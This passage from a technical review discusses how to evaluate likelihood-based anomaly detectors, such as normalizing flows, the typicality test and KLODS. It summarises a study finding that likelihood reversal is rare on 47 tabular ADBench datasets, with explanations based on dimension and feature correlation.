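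Semantic novelty (new content) and statistical novelty (changed statistics) need separate results. Photographs of new classes that otherwise resemble the normal images test for semantic novelty, and altered copies of the normal images test for statistical novelty. Averaging the two results would hide that a CIFAR-10 model's likelihood detects random noise perfectly but does little better than chance on the new classes of CIFAR-100.

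Simple manipulations of the test data show whether a detector works only because the anomalies happen to have a certain brightness or contrast. For a CIFAR-10 model and batches of five, Zhang and colleagues found that the typicality test detected random noise perfectly. When they reduced the contrast of the noise to 2 percent, the test's AUROC fell to 0.115, while KLODS stayed at 1.000.

The typicality test detected anomalies from SVHN or CelebA almost perfectly when each was tested separately, but its AUROC was only 0.608 on batches that mixed the two. SVHN's house numbers have higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images and CelebA's faces tend to have lower ones, so these differences probably cancel in the batch average. KLODS reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the mixture.

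Results for batches mean little without the batch size, as the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues showed on house numbers.

Researchers should not tune a detector on the kind of anomaly they will test it on, because this can inflate the results. KLIP, for example, detected tumours better with settings tuned on tumours than with settings tuned on artificial stars. If tuning needs examples, researchers should use a different kind of anomaly and report which kind they used.

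Comparisons between scores should also use the same trained model. The published results for the compression score came from a modified version of Glow, and Zhang and colleagues could not match them using the original.

### Likelihood on 47 tabular datasets

Most of the evidence for the likelihood reversal comes from images. Kim and colleagues looked for it in all 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a standard anomaly detection benchmark. For each dataset, they trained NICE, a flow whose volume term is the same for every input, on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They then compared its likelihood as a detector with 13 others.

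A low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard, so they define the reversal by comparison with these baselines. It occurs when both conditions hold:

1. The share of baselines with a higher AUROC than the likelihood exceeds a threshold β.
2. The smallest lead among those baselines exceeds a threshold γ.

They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6. No dataset met the definition.

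The second condition is lenient, because a single baseline that is barely ahead keeps a dataset from counting as a reversal. If likelihood scored 0.07, twelve baselines scored 0.90 and one scored 0.08, the smallest lead would be 0.01 and the dataset would not count. But no dataset would have qualified even if the definition had used the largest lead, which was at most 0.166 across the 47 datasets.

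The likelihood's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 baselines also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the best of them reached only 0.632. Across all the datasets, the likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best baseline.

The ranking of methods is less certain than the finding that the reversal is rare, because Kim and colleagues chose one configuration per method by its average AUROC on the same 47 datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. The flow depended little on this tuning, however, since choosing the best settings for each dataset separately would have raised its average AUROC by only 0.012.

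### Why tables differ from images

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to dimension. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the fall in entropy exceeds the divergence in every dimension, the anomalies' average likelihood advantage grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the dimensions are also independent, the spread of the log-likelihoods grows only with the square root of that number, so the AUROC falls towards zero.

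For the shrunken Gaussian, with half the standard deviation of the normal data, the AUROC is 0.30 in one dimension, 0.20 in two and 0.02 in ten. Low dimension therefore makes a reversal milder but does not prevent one. Images showed the same pattern when Kim and colleagues reduced CIFAR-100 and SVHN images from 1,024 components to 30. The AUROC rose from 0.084 to 0.349, still well below 0.5. Something other than low dimension must explain why tabular anomalies seldom have higher likelihood than normal data.

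Their other explanation is that the columns of a table are less correlated than the pixels of an image. A flow trained on images can apply what it learns about neighbouring pixels to unfamiliar images, but columns such as age, income and account type share no such pattern.

One measure of overall correlation is the ratio of intrinsic dimension to the number of features, which falls as features become more dependent. The ratio was at most 2 percent for four image datasets and between 39 and 81 percent for four tabular datasets. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow was not among the two best methods, 82 percent had a ratio below 50 percent. This is weak evidence linking correlation to the flow's weaker results, because the corresponding share for the other 19 datasets is not given.

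Plain likelihood with a one-sided threshold is therefore a reasonable first choice for tables with up to about 100 features of different kinds. On these datasets it also beat the typicality test overall. It may also suit features from pretrained networks, since the flow beat all the deep baselines on nine of ten sets of image and text features. Plain likelihood is a poor choice for raw pixels and for raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features and which Kim and colleagues left out of their study.

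The right test depends on which anomalies are likely, as well as on the type of data. Readings from a sensor stuck at its usual average can have a higher likelihood than those from a working sensor, even in a table with only a few columns. If such faults are plausible, the analyst should use a two-sided threshold or test batches of readings for too little variation.
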